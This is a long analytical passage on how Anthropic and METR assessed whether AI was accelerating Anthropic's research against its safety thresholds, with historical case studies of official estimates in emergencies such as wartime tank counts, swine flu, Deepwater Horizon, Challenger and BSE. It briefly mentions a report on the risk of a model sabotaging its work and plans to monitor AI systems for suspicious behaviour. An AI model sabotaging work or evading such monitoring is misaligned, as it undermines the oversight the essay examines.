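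Even a well-designed survey of this kind would have been weak evidence. Suppose a model just above the threshold would get 0 of 16 half the time, because staff are unsure or change their minds when asked again, while a model below the threshold would always get 0. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so someone who started with a 20% probability that the model had crossed the threshold should lower it only to 11% after seeing 0 of 16.

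Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI, said that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development temporarily. Thezvi thought the release was right, but argued that anyone who sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold has not ruled that out. This objection seems correct by the standard Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 a year earlier. The practical difference was smaller than it sounds, because Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections. As lifearchitect (2026) noted in *The Memo*, Anthropic also chose to publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as the next threshold would have required.

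METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence, rather than the survey, persuaded it. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. Much of it existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have guided the decision to release it. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had already given selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

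### Twelve times as productive

Companies also ask staff how much faster AI makes them. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median answer was that the model doubled a person's output, but answers ranged from 1.3 to eight times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's best unreleased model put the figure at about 12 times on average in informal polls in October 2026. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

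METR considered the polls very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose that half the time it takes to improve a model goes into waiting for experiments to run, and AI cannot shorten the wait. If staff did everything else 12 times as fast, the whole process would speed up by

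1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

An earlier claim that Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had sped up people's work by a factor of about 1.55. It also suggests that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

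Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but has its own weaknesses. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, researchers' effective output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

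### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

How much AI speeds up research became a formal question under Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The company also promised regular risk reports with outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described the new policy as dependent on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

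One threshold in the policy is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling, so a forecast is enough to trigger it. Doubt alone was enough under the 2025 rule but no longer is.

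In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". The company then gave METR unusually deep access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and the amount of code written. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the access, which also included about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

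METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

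The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index result alone could not show whether progress had doubled. On that result, a policy that required proof of a doubling would not have applied, but one that applied unless a doubling was ruled out would have. The figure of 1.9 also depends partly on how the index's designers spaced its scale.

METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

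Outsiders could not see all of this from released models alone. An earlier estimate of 1.7 times, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, did not include the newest internal models. As thezvi points out, someone with only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. After METR's report appeared, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly objected that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he put the acceleration at about 1.4 times.

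In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores. It would put the acceleration just below METR's statistical interval but within the range METR considered plausible. Rodriguez also cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who replied that the scores were only the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR had also repeated the calculation with different methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure of around two.

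METR separately reviewed both the public and private versions of the August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR calculated that the private version's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The statement "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

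### A company as its own judge

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say how much they depended on redacted material. But it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

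Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety argument, since METR's main worry was rapid progress. But it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision to redact.

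There is a good case for letting companies use their judgement when tests are inconclusive. They know their models best, and waiting for definitive evidence about biological weapons could mean waiting for an attack. Anthropic has also disclosed more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes coming to value the company's regular reports, after initial scepticism, because they revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

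However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, designed the survey, chose which answers to question and decided what METR could publish. In METR's review of the Opus 4.6 evidence, Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely, but did not. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. Among other outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment.

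These objections matter much more when a company clears a model than when it adds safeguards. If OpenAI overestimated ChatGPT Agent's abilities in biology, the burden of unnecessary safeguards fell on the company and its customers. But if Anthropic had wrongly cleared Opus 4.6, people with no say in the decision could have been harmed. A company's own judgement may therefore be enough to justify a precaution, while a decision that no precaution is needed calls for evidence that others can check.

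### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing for its upcoming public share sale that it had reached its threshold for faster research. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

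Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for proof of a doubling before applying its safeguards. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so the safeguards would have come late. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had already occurred.

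A forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. METR listed Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. Anthropic's IPO filing does not say which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. In the same filing, Anthropic offered shares at $70 to $78, which would value it at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The offering gives Anthropic mixed incentives. Investors may welcome faster progress but not the restrictions that could follow from it, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits.

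Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The stronger safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were ready on the day of the release. In the November filing, however, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would report further.

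## What happened when governments acted on rough official estimates in past emergencies?

Nobody will be able to check Anthropic's forecast of faster research for some time. In earlier emergencies, governments also acted on figures they knew were rough, and in some cases a much better figure came out later. The five cases here are not a representative sample, because people tend to study emergencies in which an estimate was badly wrong or strikingly right. They still help show where errors came from and how faithfully an expert's doubts were passed on to the person who had to decide.

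### German tank production, 1940 to 1945

The Allies needed to know how many tanks Germany was building but could not count them at the factories. According to Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), analysts extrapolated from pre-war production or worked out how much equipment the German army ought to need. Secret sources and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any level of output, and usually settled on whatever seemed reasonable. These methods led the Allies to believe that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks.

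In early 1943 a division of the American embassy in London began using a different proxy, the serial numbers on captured equipment. It started with tyres, then collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured papers such as log books and repair records.

Statisticians now call the underlying puzzle the German tank problem. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the enemy is equally likely to capture any of them. If the enemy has *k* serial numbers and the highest is *m*, *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the best estimate of the total as

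*m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

If the five captured tanks are numbered 14, 33, 47, 62 and 80, then *m* is 80, *k* is 5, and the estimate is 80 + 16 − 1 = 95. The formula works because the captured numbers should be spread fairly evenly. The 75 missing numbers below 80 fall into five gaps, an average of 15 per gap, so it is reasonable to expect about 15 more tanks above 80.

The same reasoning shows how wrong the estimate could be. If the numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, the factory must have made at least 80 tanks. If it had made 144 or more, there would be less than a 5% chance that five tanks captured at random would all have numbers of 80 or below. Five serial numbers are therefore enough to narrow the total to between 80 and about 143.

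German tank serial numbers had gaps. Each type had its own range, each manufacturer had bands within that range, and a new model always started in a new block of 100, even if the old block was unfinished. Applying the simple formula would therefore have overestimated the number of tanks. The analysts found the problem by looking at the last two digits. Among Mark II tanks, 42% of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last, so the Germans had evidently left many blocks incomplete. The analysts used these proportions to correct their totals and checked the results against engine numbers.

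Gearboxes and the moulds for the tyres on a tank's road wheels had simpler numbering. Before the Normandy landings, Allied commanders worried about rumours that Germany was making large numbers of a new tank, the Panther. The analysts had two Panthers to examine. On one, about 20 tyres came from the same maker, and the highest mould number was 77. Ruggles and Brodie estimated that the maker had about 80 moulds, which is also what the formula gives. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce, and each tank had 48 of these wheels. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records later showed that it had made 276 that month.

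Those records also allowed a comparison of the two methods for tanks as a whole.

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional estimates of German tank numbers were four to eight times too high. Ruggles and Brodie blame the myth of German invincibility that followed the quick victories in Poland and France. They do not name a military operation that changed because of the method's lower total, but the Allies learned from its Panther figure to expect more of these tanks than they had planned for.

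The method also failed in some cases. The analysts underestimated production of assault guns (guns mounted on a tank chassis) by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943, because teams in the field had neglected to record the vehicles' markings. A separate estimate based on the guns themselves was about right, but the analysts did not adopt it, even though they knew the two figures conflicted.

The estimate for the V-1 flying bomb, by contrast, was too high. Analysts estimated from the numbers on its components that Germany had made 18,000 in June and July 1944, but the true figure was probably no more than 6,000. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal kept the factories from assembling them. The analysts could see that Germany was launching far fewer bombs than they had estimated, but they could not explain the difference until after the war.

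### The swine flu vaccine, 1976

In early 1976 an American army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency for infectious diseases, found that he had swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) tells the story from official files and interviews with the people involved. Experts believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus from one another, but searches elsewhere found no human cases except those traced to pigs.

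Nobody could measure how far the virus would spread or how many people it would kill, and no laboratory test could show how dangerous it was. Experts relied on analogies with very few past pandemics. Both of the virus's surface proteins differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and similar changes had preceded the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Some experts also believed that pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, so another was nearly due.

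On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the CDC. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures, which they regarded as personal judgements, not science. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some members may have used the same figure for two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as severe as in 1918. A member who meant 2% for each would have put the chance of another 1918 at 0.04%, while one who meant 20% for each would have put it at 4%, a hundred times higher. Because nobody gave a number, nobody noticed that members who seemed to agree might have differed by that much.

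The danger then seemed to grow as word of it moved up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked a senior official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown". Mathews took this to mean that it was greater than zero, and thought no politician could later defend having done nothing. That same day he told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", though no member of the committee had predicted that.

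In his memorandum, Sencer called the situation "go or no go", which combined several choices into one. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs and had to know within about two weeks whether to order them. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, but the decision whether to inject some 200 million people with it could have waited for months. At the committee's meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered, according to a reporter who was there.

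The CDC argued that stockpiling the vaccine and waiting might leave too little time to protect people. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, air travel could spread the virus across the country in less than two months, and the agency expected a vaccination campaign to take two to three months. Some state officials, however, thought they could vaccinate everyone within six weeks in a real emergency. Neustadt and Fineberg found the CDC's only written study of the question weak, partly because it assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays.

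President Gerald Ford tried to find out whether the experts had doubts. On 24 March he met a group of them at the White House and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none. He offered to wait in his office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. But Alexander was not at the meeting, because the officials who drew up the list either did not know him or did not propose him. Several people there believed Ford had already decided, and one later regretted not telling him to hold back the injections until the threat was certain. Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

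By June there had been no further outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter. Trials had also shown that a single dose worked poorly in children. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and supported the programme in March, now argued for a stockpile, with volunteers trained to vaccinate their neighbourhoods at the first sign of an outbreak. The advisers voted to carry on. Several state officials said their plans had gone too far to change.

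Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians had the injection in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In late November doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. The CDC later put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinations and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

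The original fear could still have been reasonable, because an event with a 2% to 20% chance usually does not happen. The 1918 pandemic killed about 4,000 of every million Americans. If the chance of a repeat was 0.04%, a perfect vaccine would have saved an average of 1.6 lives per million people vaccinated. If the chance was 4%, it would have saved 160. The vaccine caused about 0.5 deaths and 9.5 cases of paralysis per million. On deaths alone, vaccination was better than having no vaccine, even at the lowest odds. But the government could also have made the vaccine and kept it in refrigerators. That would have cost almost as much and caused no paralysis. Whether it would have saved nearly as many lives depended on how fast the states could give out the vaccine, which nobody had tested.

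### The Icelandic ash cloud, April 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines in ash over Indonesia before the crew restarted them. International guidance was for pilots to avoid ash at any concentration. This rule worked well enough near remote volcanoes, because airlines could fly around the ash. When Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, erupted on 14 April 2010, the wind carried its ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world.

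Officials did not know how much ash was in the air along each route, or how much an engine could safely take in. They used a computer model at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, to forecast where the wind would carry the ash. Its results depended on rough estimates of how much ash the volcano was producing. Officials had no figure for how much ash was safe for an engine, so they treated any forecast of ash as a reason to close the airspace. Over about six days, airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights, stranding or delaying some 10 million passengers.

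On 20 April Britain's Civil Aviation Authority replaced the old rule with a limit, allowing flights wherever the forecast concentration was below 2 milligrams per cubic metre. In May it allowed flights for a limited time in concentrations of up to 4 milligrams. The volcano was still erupting when the rule changed, but aircraft and engine makers had now accepted a safe level for the first time. The limit was largely an expert judgement based on past encounters and general knowledge of engines, because no one had carried out a programme of tests that ran engines for long periods in thin ash.

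No airliner crashed or lost its engines because of the eruption. This is weak evidence on whether 2 milligrams was the right limit, because few if any aircraft probably spent long in air with nearly that much ash. A German research aircraft flew for about an hour in roughly a tenth of that concentration without engine damage. The complete ban was probably too strict for much of the airspace it closed, but when the eruption ended it was still unclear how much safety margin the new limit left.

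### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010

On 20 April, the day British airspace reopened, an explosion struck the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig sank two days later, and oil began to pour from a broken pipe on the sea floor, about 5,000 feet down. No instrument was in place to measure the flow.

The staff of a presidential commission later traced where the official figures came from. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft working paper, the first estimate of up to 1,000 barrels a day apparently came from BP, with no supporting documents. The second came from a single page that a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for oceans and weather, emailed to the response team without being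 asked. The scientist had watched the oil leaving the pipe and assumed an opening 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second, and a mixture that was half oil and half gas and other material. The volume of oil is then

π × (0.2 m)² × 0.15 m/s × 0.5 ≈ 0.0094 m³/s,

or about 5,100 barrels a day. The scientist thought the speed could be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which gives a range of about 2,400 to 10,200 barrels, and the calculation left out a second leak altogether.

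In the email, the scientist called the figure a very rough estimate and meant to warn officials that the flow was several times the official 1,000 barrels. On 28 April Rear Admiral Mary Landry, who was leading the federal response, told reporters that the output "could be as much as 5,000 barrels". Her statement presented the middle of a wide range as its upper end and left out the second leak. The government kept the 5,000-barrel figure for a month.

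People outside the government made better estimates with less information. On 1 May the oceanographer Ian MacDonald estimated the flow at 26,500 barrels a day from a Coast Guard map of the slick, using a method that is established but unreliable for large spills. On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video of the main leak. Within a day three scientists had used it to estimate the flow, one of them with software that tracks billows in the plume from frame to frame. Adjusted for gas, their estimates ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day from that leak alone. BP replied that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately.

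The official figure then rose in stages.

| Date of announcement | Official estimate, in barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 24 April | up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | up to 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 25,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

A new group of government and outside scientists produced the estimate of 27 May. It was easy to misread because its upper part was a collection of the lowest figures that members of one team considered possible. Some of those members had also produced maximum estimates, several above 50,000 barrels a day, which the group did not publish because it thought them unreliable. Another team measured how much oil a tube inserted into the pipe was collecting. The Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* gives that team's result as at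 least 11,000 barrels a day, more than twice the earlier figure.

The estimates became accurate only when engineers could measure pressure directly. A sensor placed above the well in mid-June pointed to about 60,000 barrels a day, and readings in July, just before the well was closed, gave 53,000, plus or minus 10%. A later expert assessment left these numbers unchanged, according to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011). The *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) also supports a rate of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day and a total of about 5 million barrels. The flow had been about twelve times the figure the government used for most of May.

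Officials said the clean-up did not depend on the official estimate, because they had prepared for a worst case from the start. Some evidence supports this, since by 23 April the Coast Guard and NOAA had a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. But they did not publish it, and the public was not told which number the response was based on. The commission's staff were told that NOAA asked to release its own worst-case models and the White House budget office refused.

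The low estimate may have done more damage to attempts to close the well. In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the top of the well faster than the oil could push it out. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's finding that several government scientists later thought the attempt had more likely failed because BP did not pump fast enough to overcome the flow, which was many times the official estimate. Few people in government could have caught such a mistake. The agency that regulated offshore drilling had at most four or five staff at BP's operations centre in Houston, and the National Commission's *Stopping the Spill* reports that they did not try to judge whether an operation was likely to work.

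The blog Bud's Offshore Energy disputes this explanation and argues that the top kill would probably have succeeded on 28 May if Steven Chu, the energy secretary, had not stopped it over the objections of BP's engineers. Chu's team feared that the pressure would force oil out through the sides of the well. The well later held when it was closed from above, which supports the blog's view that it was strong enough, but Chu could not have known that in May. The scientists' account is also a judgement made afterwards, so the low estimate is only a plausible cause of the failure.

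### Imperial College's Report 9, March 2020

In March 2020 the British government had to decide how strictly to limit contact between people, without knowing how many were infected with the new coronavirus or how many would die. It had too few tests to count infections, so ministers and their advisers relied on models. Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known modelling study, Report 9, on 16 March.

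Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, an estimate based mainly on data from China and adjusted for the older British population. If nobody changed their behaviour, their model predicted that 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. Multiplying 65 million people by 81% and then by 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths, which is most of that total. If the true death rate had been half as high, about half as many people would have died.

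A second result mattered more for policy. The government was then trying to slow the epidemic without stopping it. In the model, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly would halve deaths to about 250,000, but hospitals would still need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as they could provide. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that the only workable option was to force infections down and keep them low, possibly until there was a vaccine.

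On the day Report 9 appeared, the government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The report was one of several causes of this change. The government's advisers had already seen much of the modelling, other research groups had reached similar conclusions, and officials could see from hospital figures that the epidemic was moving faster than they had thought.

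Nobody can check the projection of 510,000 deaths against what happened, because it described a country that took no action. More than 150,000 people in the United Kingdom had died of Covid-19 by the end of 2021, despite three national lockdowns in England and a vaccine. Some of the projection's assumptions can be checked, however. Antibody surveys later put the death rate in England's first wave at about 0.9%, the same as in the report. The model assumed that infections had been doubling every five days, but they were probably doubling about every three. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its 2025 report on political decisions, cited a modelled estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

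### Checks, second chances and doubts

The serial numbers were the easiest of these proxies to check, because a tank carried many of them. If the chassis and gearbox numbers gave the same total, an error in both was unlikely. Officials in the Gulf could have had a similar check in late April by giving their video to outside experts, who needed only a day once they had it. The swine flu and Covid-19 forecasts could not be tested in time, but some of their inputs could. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without swine flu, which was evidence against a pandemic, and British hospital admissions showed how fast Covid-19 infections were doubling.

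Checking an estimate helps only if someone is ready to act on the result. The analysts in London had the right figure for assault guns and did not use it. In the swine flu programme, officials had six months between Ford's announcement and the first injection to change course, but nobody had said in advance what would justify doing so. Neustadt and Fineberg think this was the main omission. They suggest that when officials make a decision, they write down their assumptions and the evidence that would change it. Sencer could, for instance, have ordered the vaccine at once and made its use depend on a second outbreak of a given size.

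Some decisions are also much easier to reverse than others. A regulator that reopens airspace can close it again the next morning, but nobody can undo a vaccination. Waiting can be just as irreversible. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many.

In two of the cases, the person at the top received a conclusion without the range of opinion behind it. Ford asked for objections and got none, although Alexander had raised his two weeks earlier. The NOAA scientist warned in an email that the figure was rough and probably low, but that warning was missing from the press conference.

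An error in an estimate matters more the closer the estimate is to the point where the decision would change. Report 9's figures were rough, but it projected that hospitals would need eight times the beds they had even if the epidemic were slowed. That projection could have been three or four times too high and hospitals would still have been overwhelmed. The top kill had no such margin, because BP had to pump mud into the well faster than the well could push it out. If the scientists who spoke to the commission are right, an error in the estimated flow rate was enough to make the operation fail.

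## When did official estimates reassure people wrongly?

The swine flu programme guarded against a pandemic that never came. In the four cases below, officials made the opposite mistake by telling people that a danger was remote or absent when it was real, or when nobody had yet checked.

### Past survival and the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official Rogers Commission report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers at NASA, the American space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000.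 If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, so it could not support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. It was also only weak evidence against the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. At that rate, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, compared with nearly 100% at the managers' rate. Someone who started with even odds on the two figures should still have given the engineers' a 44% chance of being right.

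NASA's range safety officer had drawn on a longer record of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. Managers rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights.

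There had also been warnings on earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several of them, but officials counted these flights as successes, though they were closer to near misses. In one case the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. A ring in a test had failed only when cut to a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

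The night before Challenger launched in 36°F air, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. People on both sides looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear link to temperature. The link became clear when the Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

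Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' advice against launching Challenger in the cold after NASA objected to it. One manager testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The engineers had too little data on cold launches to prove it was unsafe.

Feynman found that schedule pressure had weakened standards elsewhere too. An early rule for the main engines required two samples to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Then turbine blades cracked in one test after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which left no margin. It defended this limit by citing a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure,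 a definition under which no engine had failed.

Each step had an apparently logical argument behind it, and Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch. But every step made it easier to certify the next flight on time. Thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's saturated tests was similar, since the company could decide a test was too easy after a model had passed it.

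The shuttle's software team had avoided this. A separate group tested every program as a hostile customer would. Everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious, and only about six had been found. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because such tests seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

### The lost caveats about BSE

In November 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. The government needed to know whether people could catch it from beef. Nobody could test this directly, and similar human diseases can take decades to cause symptoms.

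Ministers asked a small group of scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, for advice. The group relied mainly on an analogy with scrapie, a related disease of sheep that people had lived with for some 200 years without apparent harm. It thought cattle had probably caught BSE from feed made from sheep with scrapie. In February 1989 the group called the risk to people "remote". It also warned that "if our assessments of these likelihoods are incorrect, the implications would be extremely serious", and that complete reassurance might not be possible for a decade or more.

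The word "remote" spread much further than the warnings. Lord Phillips, a judge who led a public inquiry into BSE, reported in 2000 that officials had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were established scientific fact. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government's chief medical officer announced that everyone could safely eat British beef.

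In 1993 the next chief medical officer said there was no scientific evidence that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease. This was true but not very informative. If people had begun eating infected beef in the mid-1980s and the disease took ten years to appear, there would have been no human cases in 1993 whether or not BSE was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio of finding none was close to 1. Unlike the shuttle's safe flights, which were weak evidence because there were few of them, the absence of human cases was weak evidence because it was too early to look, however many people had eaten beef.

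Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports that scientists had changed their view of the risk by September 1994, and that at least some of the people who spoke for the government knew humans might be vulnerable. In a later parliamentary debate, one speaker complained that the official line had not acknowledged that other views might be valid (Hansard, 2001).

The Phillips inquiry, as quoted in The Independent, found that most of those responsible believed BSE posed no risk to humans but "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude". They left out the doubts because they feared how people would react. Phillips did not conclude that ministers had lied.

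The campaign to reassure the public may also have weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food, but the ban protected people only if slaughterhouse workers removed these organs carefully. Workers who kept hearing that beef was safe had less reason to be careful. In 1995, inspectors making unannounced visits found failings at nearly half of the slaughterhouses. Ordinary carelessness and weak enforcement caused some of these failings, so it is hard to say how much the reassurance contributed.

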